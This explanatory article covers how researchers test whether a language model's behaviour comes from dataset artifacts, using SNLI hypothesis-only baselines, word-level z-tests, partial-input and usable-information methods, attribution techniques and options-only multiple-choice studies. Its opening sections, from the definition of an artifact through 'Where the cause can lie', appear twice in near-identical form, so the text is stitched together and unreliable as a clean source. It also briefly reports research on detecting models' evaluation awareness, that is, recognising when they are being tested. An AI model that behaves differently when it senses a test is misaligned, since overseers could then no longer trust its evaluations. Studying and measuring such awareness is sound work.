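# How researchers decide whether a model's behaviour comes from dataset artifacts

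## What is a dataset artifact, and what does it mean to say that one explains a behaviour?

A dataset artifact is an accidental pattern in the data used to train or test a machine-learning model. It comes from how people put the data together, and it would not appear in a perfect sample of the task. A model can learn an artifact instead of the skill its developers wanted, and a test score can reflect an artifact instead of the ability or bias the test is meant to measure. So when a language model behaves strangely or scores suspiciously well, researchers have to ask whether something in the data explains it.

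The best-known case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). For years the standard dataset was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. The premises were photo captions, and paid crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

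Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises it should in principle need to choose a label. It picked the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% with a neural network. Researchers usually call a model trained on only part of the input a partial-input baseline.

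The crowdworkers' habits explain most of this. Someone who has to write a false sentence quickly, about a photograph they can't see, is likely to use "nobody" or say that the people in it are asleep. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 hypotheses with "Nobody", all of them contradictions, and 108 with "sleeping", 88% of them contradictions. True hypotheses tended to replace a specific word with a general one, and neutral ones tended to add a reason or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, the guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true hypothesis, and *animal* and *outdoors* both became strong signs of entailment.

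This work is old, and the models involved were tiny by present standards. But researchers have since examined the SNLI case from nearly every angle, so it is a good example for seeing which conclusions the 67% result supported and which it didn't.

### Artifacts and the things people confuse with them

Let $x$ be an input with label $y$, and let $f(x)$ indicate whether $x$ has a given feature, such as containing the word "nobody". Let $D$ be the distribution that the dataset samples, and $D^*$ the ideal distribution that careful experts would get by sampling the task itself. The feature is a dataset artifact if $f(x)$ and $y$ correlate in $D$ but not in $D^*$.

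Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple model of how the sampling creates the correlation. Imagine a collector who draws film reviews from an unbiased pool, where half the reviews containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative. Whenever a negative one comes up, the collector throws it back with probability $r$. For each positive "amazing" review that stays, $1-r$ negative ones stay, so the share of positives is

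$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

With no bias ($r = 0$), this is one half. At $r = 0.5$ it is two thirds, and it approaches 1 as $r$ does. The formula does not depend on the number of reviews, so collecting more data by the same procedure leaves the skew unchanged. It only makes the skew easier to detect, which is the basis of a statistical test that Gardner and colleagues propose.

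The definition is hard to apply because nobody can sample from $D^*$, and people disagree about what it contains. A *legitimate correlation* is one that would survive in ideal data. The word "amazing" shows how hard it is to decide which correlations qualify. Real reviews that contain it are mostly positive, which is useful evidence for a company that wants to sort reviews. Gardner and colleagues grant this, but argue that in a test of language understanding no single word should carry information about the label, since "amazing" can be negated or used sarcastically. They therefore consider every such simple correlation spurious.

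Poliak and colleagues are less critical of one of their other datasets, where a hypothesis-only model correctly guessed that some experts were sentient and that a campaign was not. The model was relying on a regularity of the world, which they distinguish from a crowdworker's habit. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), writing about image classifiers in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, likewise say that whether a feature is called an artifact or a benign cue often depends on domain knowledge and on what people expect of the model. That seems right, and it means that an investigator has to say what the task is before calling anything an artifact.

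An artifact is a property of data, whereas a *shortcut* is a rule a model has learned that relies on an artifact instead of the intended skill. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, and it distinguishes the opportunity in the data from the rule the model learns. In the paper's toy example, the training pictures always show stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A plain, fully connected network learned to classify the shapes by location, and its accuracy fell to chance once they moved. A convolutional network, whose design makes it largely insensitive to a shape's location, could not have learned that shortcut from the same data.

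Labelling errors are different from artifacts. The SNLI test set pairs "A white greyhound dog wearing a muzzle runs around a track" with "The dog is racing other dogs" and wrongly labels the pair entailment. Vu, Greco and colleagues, who found this error and reported it in *Grounded Textual Entailment* (2018), rechecked a sample of 527 pairs and rejected 7% of the entailment labels, 16% of the contradictions and 2% of the neutrals. Correcting every such error would still leave "nobody" associated with contradiction, because the sentences that contain it really do contradict their premises. The problem with artifacts is the mix of examples in the dataset; as Gururangan and colleagues put it, artifacts "do not render any particular example incorrect".

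A leaked test item is one that was in the model's training data. It can raise a score even if no feature correlates with any label, because the model only needs to have memorized the answer. New pairs from the same crowdworkers under the same instructions would remove the benefit of a leak but would still contain the artifact.

### Where the cause can lie

When a model behaves oddly and researchers find a suspicious regularity in a dataset, the cause of the behaviour can lie in the test, in what the model learned from its training, or in a tendency the model has regardless of either. Each cause needs a different fix, so it is worth identifying the cause before attempting one.

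A fault in the *test data* can make a model look capable or biased when it isn't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examnes benchmarks in which an AI judge reads the log of another AI system's work and has to name the step where it went wrong. In one benchmark, the errors had been planted deliberately. In 310 of the 311 logs from one system, a text-game agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is therefore correct on 99.7% of those logs, without using what the reasoning says. GPT-4.1, which read the logs, found 58.8% of the errors. A near-perfect score on those logs is therefore not evidence of debugging skill.

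Research on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, has run into a similar problem. Researchers train a detector on a model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary chats. They commonly report its AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random test prompt above a random chat. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two test prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two chats score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A high AUROC shows that some difference separates the two groups, but that difference may be superficial. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that earlier work by Devbunova found that standard detectors mostly tracked the format of the prompt. Training on pairs that broke the link between format and context did recover a genuine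 signal.

In other cases the model has learned the behaviour from its *training data or rewards*. Much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on correctly labelled multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option at test time, the models chose that option on 97–100% of items. Without any tag the models still averaged 72–78% correct, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem.

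Rewards can do the same. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way on factual questions, which call for web search, and mathematics problems, which call for running code. In one run, all the factual questions carried a meaningless tag that looked like a web-index entry. When the tag later appeared on school-level maths problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did little to discourage needless searches that left the answer correct.

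The remaining possibility is a *general tendency* of the model, which would show up whatever data the researchers used. In Jia and Wu's experiment, control models fine-tuned on the same questions without tags still chose the wrongly tagged option on 12–16% of items. Some of those choices are ordinary mistakes that coincided with the tag. But a Qwen model fine-tuned only on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with no tagged items, followed the misleading tag in 59.7% of its answers. A model may well take "(Reward: 5)" as a hint just because it reads like one. How much of the 97–100% counts as learned from the tagged data therefore depends on which control one subtracts, and I don't think there is a neutral choice.

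## What is a dataset artifact, and what does it mean to say that one explains a behaviour?

A dataset artifact is an accidental regularity in the data that researchers use to train or test a machine-learning model. It comes from how people put the data together, and a perfect sample of the task would not contain it. A model can learn an artifact instead of the skill its developers wanted. A test score can also reflect an artifact instead of the ability or bias the test is meant to measure. So when a language model behaves strangely or scores suspiciously well, researchers have to ask whether something in the data explains it.

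The best-known case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). For years a standard dataset for this task was SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has about 570,000 pairs. Its makers used photo captions as premises and paid crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

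Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should in principle have had no basis for choosing a label, but it picked the right one for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% with a neural network. A model that is given only part of the input in this way is usually called a partial-input baseline.

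The crowdworkers' habits probably explain most of this. Someone who has to write a false sentence about a photograph, quickly and without seeing it, will use "nobody" or say that the people in it are asleep. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 hypotheses with "Nobody", all of them contradictions, and 108 with "sleeping", 88% of which were contradictions. For true hypotheses, workers tended to replace a specific word with a general one, and for neutral ones they often added a reason or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, the guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true hypothesis, and *animal* and *outdoors* both became strong signs of entailment.

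The SNLI work is old now, and its models were tiny by present standards. But researchers have since studied the case from nearly every angle, which makes it a good example of what the 67% result did and didn't support.

### Artifacts and the things people confuse with them

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its label, and $f(x)$ a feature that an input either has or lacks, such as containing the word "nobody". Let $D$ be the distribution that the dataset samples, and $D^*$ the ideal one, which careful experts would get by sampling the task itself. The feature is a dataset artifact if $f(x)$ and $y$ correlate in $D$ but not in $D^*$.

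Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple model of how sampling creates the correlation. Imagine a collector who draws film reviews from an unbiased pool, where half the reviews containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative. Whenever a negative one comes up, the collector throws it back with probability $r$. For each positive "amazing" review that stays, $1-r$ negative ones stay, so the share of positives is

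$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

The formula gives one half when there is no bias ($r = 0$), two thirds at $r = 0.5$, and values approaching 1 as $r$ approaches 1. It doesn't depend on the number of reviews, so collecting more data by the same procedure doesn't change the skew. More data only makes the skew easier to detect, which is the basis of a statistical test that Gardner and colleagues propose.

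The definition is hard to apply because nobody can sample from $D^*$, and people disagree about what it contains. A *legitimate correlation* is one that would survive in ideal data, but the word "amazing" shows how hard it is to decide which correlations qualify. Most real reviews that contain it are positive, so it is useful evidence for a company that wants to sort reviews. Gardner and colleagues grant this, but argue that in a test of language understanding no single word should carry information about the label, since "amazing" can be negated or used sarcastically. In their view, every such simple correlation is spurious.

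Poliak and colleagues are less critical of one of their other datasets, where a hypothesis-only model correctly guessed that some experts were sentient and that a campaign was not. The model used a regularity of the world, which they distinguish from a crowdworker's habit. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) likewise note in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, a paper on image classifiers, that whether something is an "artifact" or a "benign feature" often depends on domain knowledge and on what people expect of the model. This seems right, and it means that an investigator has to say what the task is before calling anything an artifact.

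An artifact is a property of data, while a *shortcut* is a rule a model has learned that relies on an artifact instead of the intended skill. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, and it separates the opportunity in the data from the rule the model learns. In the paper's toy example, the training pictures always show stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A fully connected network learned to classify the shapes by location, and it did no better than guessing once they moved. A convolutional network trained on the same pictures could not have taken that shortcut, because its output barely depends on where a shape sits.

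Labelling errors are different from artifacts. The SNLI test set pairs "A white greyhound dog wearing a muzzle runs around a track" with "The dog is racing other dogs" and wrongly labels the pair as entailment. Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) point out this example in *Grounded Textual Entailment*. They rechecked a sample of 527 pairs and rejected 7% of the entailment labels, 16% of the contradictions and 2% of the neutrals. Correcting all such errors would still leave "nobody" as a cue for contradiction, because the sentences that contain it really do contradict their premises. The problem with artifacts is the mix of examples in the dataset; as Gururangan and colleagues put it, artifacts "do not render any particular example incorrect".

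A leaked test item is one that was also in the model's training data. It can raise a score even when no feature correlates with any label, because the model may have memorized the answer. Testing on new pairs written by the same crowdworkers under the same instructions would remove the benefit of a leak but preserve the artifact.

### Where the cause can lie

When a model behaves oddly and researchers find a suspicious regularity in a dataset, the cause of the behaviour may lie in the test, in what the model learned from its training, or in a tendency the model has regardless of either. Each cause needs a different fix, so it helps to identify the cause first.

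An artifact in the test data can make a model look capable or biased when it isn't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined benchmarks in which an AI judge reads the log of another AI system's work and has to name the step where it went wrong. The makers of one benchmark had planted the errors themselves. In 310 of the 311 logs from one system, a text-game agent, this caused the agent's written reasoning to stop right after the error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is therefore correct 99.7% of the time, even though it ignores what the log says. GPT-4.1 read the logs and found 58.8% of the errors. A near-perfect score on those logs is therefore not evidence of debugging skill.

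Researchers studying evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, have run into a similar problem. They train a detector on a model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary chats. They often score the detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random chat. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two test prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two chats score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A high AUROC shows that the detector has found some difference between test prompts and chats, but that difference may have little to do with evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), earlier work by Devbunova found that standard detectors mostly tracked the format of the prompt. Detectors trained on pairs that broke the link between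 format and context did recover a genuine signal.

In other cases the model has learned the behaviour from its *training data or rewards*. Much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on correctly labelled multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option at test time, the models chose that option on 97–100% of items. Without any tag the models still averaged 72–78% correct, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem.

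Rewards can do the same. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent this way on factual questions, which benefit from web search, and maths problems, which benefit from running code. In one run, all the factual questions carried an irrelevant tag that looked like a web-index entry. When the tag later appeared on school-level maths problems, the agent's rate of web searches was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% without it. The reward depended only on the final answer, which could still be correct after a needless search, so it did little to discourage such searches.

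The remaining possibility is a *general tendency* of the model, which would show up whatever data the researchers used. In Jia and Wu's experiment, models fine-tuned on the same questions without tags still chose the wrongly tagged option on 12–16% of items, though some of those choices were presumably ordinary mistakes. But a Qwen model fine-tuned only on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, followed the misleading tag on 59.7% of its answers, even though that training included no tagged items. A model may well take "(Reward: 5)" as a hint because it reads like one. How much of the 97–100% researchers attribute to learning from the tagged data therefore depends on which control they subtract.

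One artifact can matter in more than one of these places. Xu and Gao also fine-tuned judges on the labels of the text-game logs. Those judges scored 99.7–100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the logs included further reasoning after the error. Judges without that fine-tuning lost at most 9 points. The test had the same flaw for all the judges, but only the fine-tuned ones had learned to depend on it.

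### Five claims that run together

When somebody says that an artifact explains a behaviour, they may mean any of the following:

1. The artifact is present in the data.
2. The model uses it.
3. That use produced the behaviour in question.
4. The behaviour appears beyond the dataset that showed it.
5. The mitigation (the change meant to fix the problem) removes the behaviour for the reason given.

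The SNLI result showed that the dataset contained artifacts, but people also took it to show that those artifacts explained models' behaviour. Gururangan and colleagues themselves concluded that the leading models at the time "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". They had split the test set into easy items, which a classifier that couldn't see the premise got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. One leading model scored 92.4% on the easy items and 69.4% on the hard ones.

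An artifact's presence in a dataset does not show that a model uses it. The 67% came from a classifier that saw no premises, and a model that gets both sentences is a different model, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested RoBERTa, a language model that reached 70% on SNLI from hypotheses alone and 91% from both sentences. They picked 300 items that a simpler model had got right and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa got 76–90% of the new labels right for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment.

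So the model mostly used the premise, but it still relied on the artifact to some extent. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports a substantial hypothesis-side bias in RoBERTa, with a gap of 23.3 points, when the premises carry no useful information. The two findings are consistent if the model uses the premise when it helps and relies on the hypothesis otherwise. Elazar and colleagues tested ten datasets and found that reliance on artifacts varies with the task and the data. Testing whether a model can identify a cue doesn't help much either, because *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) finds that models can often identify a cue without being influenced by it, or be influenced by one they can't identify.

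Even if a model does use the hypothesis to some degree, this may not be what produced the 23-point gap between easy and hard items, because the hard items may simply be harder. Vu and colleagues found more antonyms and fewer pronouns among them. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes a method that removes the items simple classifiers predict most easily. On the filtered version of SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. Cutting the training set at random to the same size lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 4.3 points. If the effects of difficulty and training-set size simply add up, which isn't guaranteed, they leave only about 15 of RoBERTa's 30 lost points for artifacts to explain. A model can also use a real artifact that is too rare to explain its score. For example, 52 sentences with "Nobody" cannot raise a score from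 34% to 67%.

When an artifact produces a behaviour, that behaviour may not carry over to other datasets. Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six. It gained nothing on the other four, and hypothesis-only models also do poorly on the later benchmark that *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced. A rule such as "nobody means contradiction" is of little use on those datasets. But the effects of an artifact can also extend beyond the original dataset. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI scored 82% and 88% on pairs that GPT-4 had written, well above their 64% and 72% on SNLI itself. The machine-written data contained the crowdworkers' habits, or something close to them.

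Researchers can also test an artifact explanation by trying to stop the model from relying on the artifact and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, devised training methods that discourage a model from ignoring the premise, and their models transferred better than a baseline on 9 of 12 datasets. The models may have begun to use the premise, but they could also have improved for some other reason. Small changes in score are harder still to interpret, because training runs differ by chance depending on their random starting point, or seed. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that removing its debiasing step lowers accuracy on SNLI by 0.20 points. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* reports that when one RoBERTa setup was trained from five seeds,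 the standard deviation of its scores was 0.4 points on one test and 14.7 on another. With a spread as large as the second, single runs before and after a fix can score very differently even if the fix did nothing.

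## How can an artifact be found in the data?

Whether a dataset contains an artifact depends only on the data, so the simplest way to look for one is to count words. Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should predict the label. If so, the items that contain a given word should have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. Their test measures how far the mix for each word differs from the mix for the whole dataset.

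Suppose that $n$ items contain the word and that a share $\hat p$ of them have a certain label. Let $p_0$ be the share to expect if the word made no difference, which is one third in a balanced dataset with three labels. Then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in $\hat p$, so $z$ gives the excess as a multiple of that size. If a word appears in 100 items and 60 of them are contradictions, the excess is 0.600 − 0.333 = 0.267, the denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 100) ≈ 0.047, and $z$ is about 5.7. A word unrelated to the label would reach that value in fewer than one in ten million samples.

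In practice, researchers test many words. SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000, so if each test had a 1% false-alarm rate, a dataset with no artifacts would still produce about 280 suspicious words. Gardner and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold for $z$ from about 2.3 to about 5.0. The invented word still exceeds the threshold with 60 contradictions, but with 50, its $z$ would be 3.5 and the test would miss it.

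In large datasets the test can flag too many words, because the share a word needs falls as $n$ grows. At $z = 5$, a word in 100 items needs a share of 57%, compared with 35.7% for a word in 10,000 items and 33.6% for a word in a million. Few words in real text are balanced that evenly across labels, so with enough data almost any common word can become a statistically significant artifact. The words with the highest $z$ for SNLI's neutral label are "for" and "to". When Gardner and colleagues repeated the test on a random 24% of the training data, far fewer words reached significance, although the crowdworkers' habits were the same.

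A high $z$ therefore doesn't mean that a word helps a model much. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, gives counts for two-word phrases in SNLI. "No one" occurs 733 times, 93% of them in examples labelled contradiction. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in examples labelled contradiction. The formula gives the two phrases almost the same $z$, about 34 and 33, but a model that guessed contradiction whenever it met "in the" would usually be wrong. An investigator needs to look at both $z$ and $\hat p$, because ranking by $\hat p$ alone gives a perfect score to any word that occurs only once.

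### Giving a model part of the item

Counting single words misses any pattern that depends on several words together or on their order. A partial-input baseline covers more, because the model can learn whatever pattern helps. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe how researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test item down to that part, then train a new model on what is left and test it. Elazar and colleagues point out why the model must be new. If researchers took a model trained on both sentences and deleted the premises only at test time, they couldn't tell whether its results reflected reliance on the hypothesis or difficulty with an unfamiliar kind of input.

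A modern model may get a high partial-input score mostly because of knowledge it already has, rather than patterns in the dataset. For example, it can estimate the height of a refrigerator without a picture. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate these two causes for benchmarks that ask questions about images or videos. They split the test questions into five parts, fine-tuned a text-only model on four of them with the answers, and scored it on the fifth. They rotated the parts until every question had a score from a model that hadn't trained on it. Then they subtracted the same model's score before fine-tuning. The difference measures how much a model can learn from regularities in the test set.

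On VSI-Bench, which asks spatial questions about videos, this raised the text-only score by 17.9 points. One reason was that more than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". On CV-Bench the gain was 13.1 points. In its questions about which object is closer, books were the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. But on MMMU, which requires a lot of subject knowledge, the score fell by 0.7 points, even though GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. When models answer MMMU questions without the images, they therefore seem to rely mostly on what they already know.

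A further method measures how much a particular feature helps. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, fine-tune one copy of a model with the feature as its only input and another with an empty input. They then compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the correct answers on held-out items:

$$\text{usable information} = \text{average of } \log_2 \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{feature})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{empty input})}.$$

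If a model assigns the right answer a probability of one third without the feature and two thirds with it, that item contributes one bit. The result depends on the model, because a small model may fail to use information that a larger one could use.

The checklist has ten tests, each of which compares such a quantity with a small threshold, usually 0.01 bits. Some check whether a feature is useful at all, and others check whether the rest of the input adds anything to it. In SNLI, the words that the premise and hypothesis share carry 0.289 bits, about 30% of the 0.969 bits in the full input. A hypothesis-only model could not find this overlap because it doesn't see the premise.

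Zhang and colleagues also tested preference datasets, which developers use to train language models. Each entry records which of two responses people preferred. In one collection from Reddit, the difference in length between the responses provided 0.066 bits of information about which one users favoured, while the full text provided 0.117. When the length difference was already supplied, the text added another 0.069 bits, so length helped predict the preference but was not enough on its own. The 0.066 and 0.069 bits add up to more than 0.117, probably because a model uses the length difference better when it is given directly than when the model has to work it out from the text.

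### Finding artifacts that nobody has guessed

The $z$-test checks every word but nothing more complex, and the checklist requires someone to name a feature first. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) start from a model's predictions on difficult items. Feature attribution highlights the words in a test item that most affected the prediction. Instance attribution estimates which training examples most affected it, but doesn't show what those examples have in common. They combine the two by highlighting the influential words in the influential training examples. One version finds these words by calculating how much an example's influence would change if each of its words changed slightly. Researchers then look for recurring words or patterns and edit test items to check them.

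Pezeshkpour and colleagues first tried this on a known artifact, ratings such as "8/10" in the text of film reviews. The combined methods put a number among the five most important words for 48–99% of the test reviews, depending on the version, compared with 64–78% for feature attribution alone. The $z$-test had no numbers in its top five but some in its top ten. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attribution methods were run on reviews chosen for containing ratings.

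The methods also found artifacts that the researchers hadn't known about. In a dataset of tweets labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, a model relied on tokens including "!", "@" and "you". Hiding "you" changed 13.6% of the predictions on tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random word. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the influential training examples often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing this to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but it reversed only 23% of the model's answers. That form of question wasn't associated with either answer, so it wasn't a dataset artifact in the strict sense, and comparing label shares wouldn't have revealed the problem.

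In a small study, the researchers planted artifacts in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. Even with the combined method, the students identified only 47.0%, compared with 31.6% with feature attribution and 3.7% with instance attribution. Pezeshkpour and colleagues stress that the method also needs a good set of test items. If the artifact points to the right answer in all of them, it will cause no mistakes to trace back.

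Later work supports looking inside training examples. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace predictions to regions of particular training images and find shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution misses. For language models, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the key evidence in a training document lies in a few tokens (words or pieces of words), so methods that average over the whole document dilute it.

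Language models can also suggest candidate artifacts. In *UNMASK* (2026), a model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that tests for it. Later checks can use this code instead of relying on the model's judgement. But such suggestions can be erratic. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) planted correlations in a dataset and asked a language model to find them, and whether it succeeded depended on the order of the texts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal representation of a text into many separate features, worked better.

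### Answering without the question

A model that does well on part of the input may do so by reasoning. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. The prompt included a few worked examples, but the models had no special training. The models significantly beat always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases on three benchmarks with four options per question, by as much as 33 percentage points.

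The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the test. If so, they should have been able to name the right letter when the prompt contained the question but the options were blank, missing or all identical. They did hardly better than the baseline. The second was that the models found some options plausible on their own. To check this, the researchers presented the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. A model that accepted the right option along with one other got half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On two of the benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing them. On the third, HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison scored higher with single options.

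Finally, the researchers asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. This worked about as well as answering from the options directly. They examined 50 ARC items that the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, had answered correctly this way. The guessed question was answerable in 43 of them, and 42% of those 43 questions, or about 18, meant the same as the original. Reconstructing the question therefore explains some of the success but far from all of it, and the rest could still come from artifacts.

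Models that write out their reasoning make this easier to study. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repeated the experiment with twelve newer models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025). Reasoning raised accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the answer options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. The researchers read 180 of the models' explanations and found both shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, and sounder methods, such as ruling out false statements. When models tried to guess the missing question on ARC, the guess had the right meaning 83% of the time if their answer was correct and 9% of the time if their answer was wrong.

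A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, so the researchers treat it as soft evidence, though it passed several checks. They also can't rule out that some questions had leaked into the training data. But reading the reasoning helps to find faulty items. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given only the options, correctly picked the engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

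An audit can give very different results if it counts every item that models can answer from the options alone as flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models do much better on the full versions of such items, but slightly worse on the items where its own method detects a shortcut.

Even when the pattern is a real artifact, a model with the full input may make little use of it, as RoBERTa did when Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premises. They compare this to teaching a person from examples that make cheating possible. A person who never gets the relevant context has to cheat, but one who has all the information may still learn the task properly. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which give reason to suspect that a full-input model relies on an artifact but can't confirm it.

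### When the baseline finds nothing

Data can contain artifacts even when a model given only part of the input scores no better than guessing. To show this, Feng and colleagues added a code word to each sentence of an SNLI pair. With code word A in the premise, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, D meant neutral and F meant contradiction. With other premise codes, B, D and F stood for different labels, so neither sentence's code identified the label on its own. A model given both codes could predict every label without understanding any English.

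Something similar happens in the real SNLI. Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. For one of these, with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", the model correctly chose contradiction, presumably because children in front of cameras tend to be smiling in photo captions. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person, though one could also call it weak common sense.

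A prompted model can miss patterns that a trained one would find. MMStar, another visual benchmark, excludes questions that language models could answer without the image. In Brown and colleagues' study, MMStar and VSI-Bench looked equally sound before fine-tuning, when the text-only model scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning on each benchmark's other test questions then added 5.4 points on MMStar but 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

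### Correlations that belong to the task

All these methods find correlations, but they don't show which ones are illegitimate. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), a reply to Gardner and colleagues, uses the example "the pizza was amazing". Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with positive reviews. The sentence stays positive if "pizza" is replaced with "film", but not if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy". The correlation with "pizza" could easily disappear among reviewers with other tastes, whereas the one with "amazing" comes from what the word means.

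The $z$-test can't distinguish these, and it can also miss a word that matters. Suppose half of all reviews, positive and negative alike, contain a negation. "Delicious" would then appear equally often in praise ("was delicious") and in complaints ("wasn't delicious"), so its $z$ would be near zero. But replacing it with "disgusting" would reverse the meaning every time. Outside such balanced cases, nearly every word will correlate somewhat with the label, so Eisenstein argues that researchers need knowledge of the task to identify the harmful correlations.

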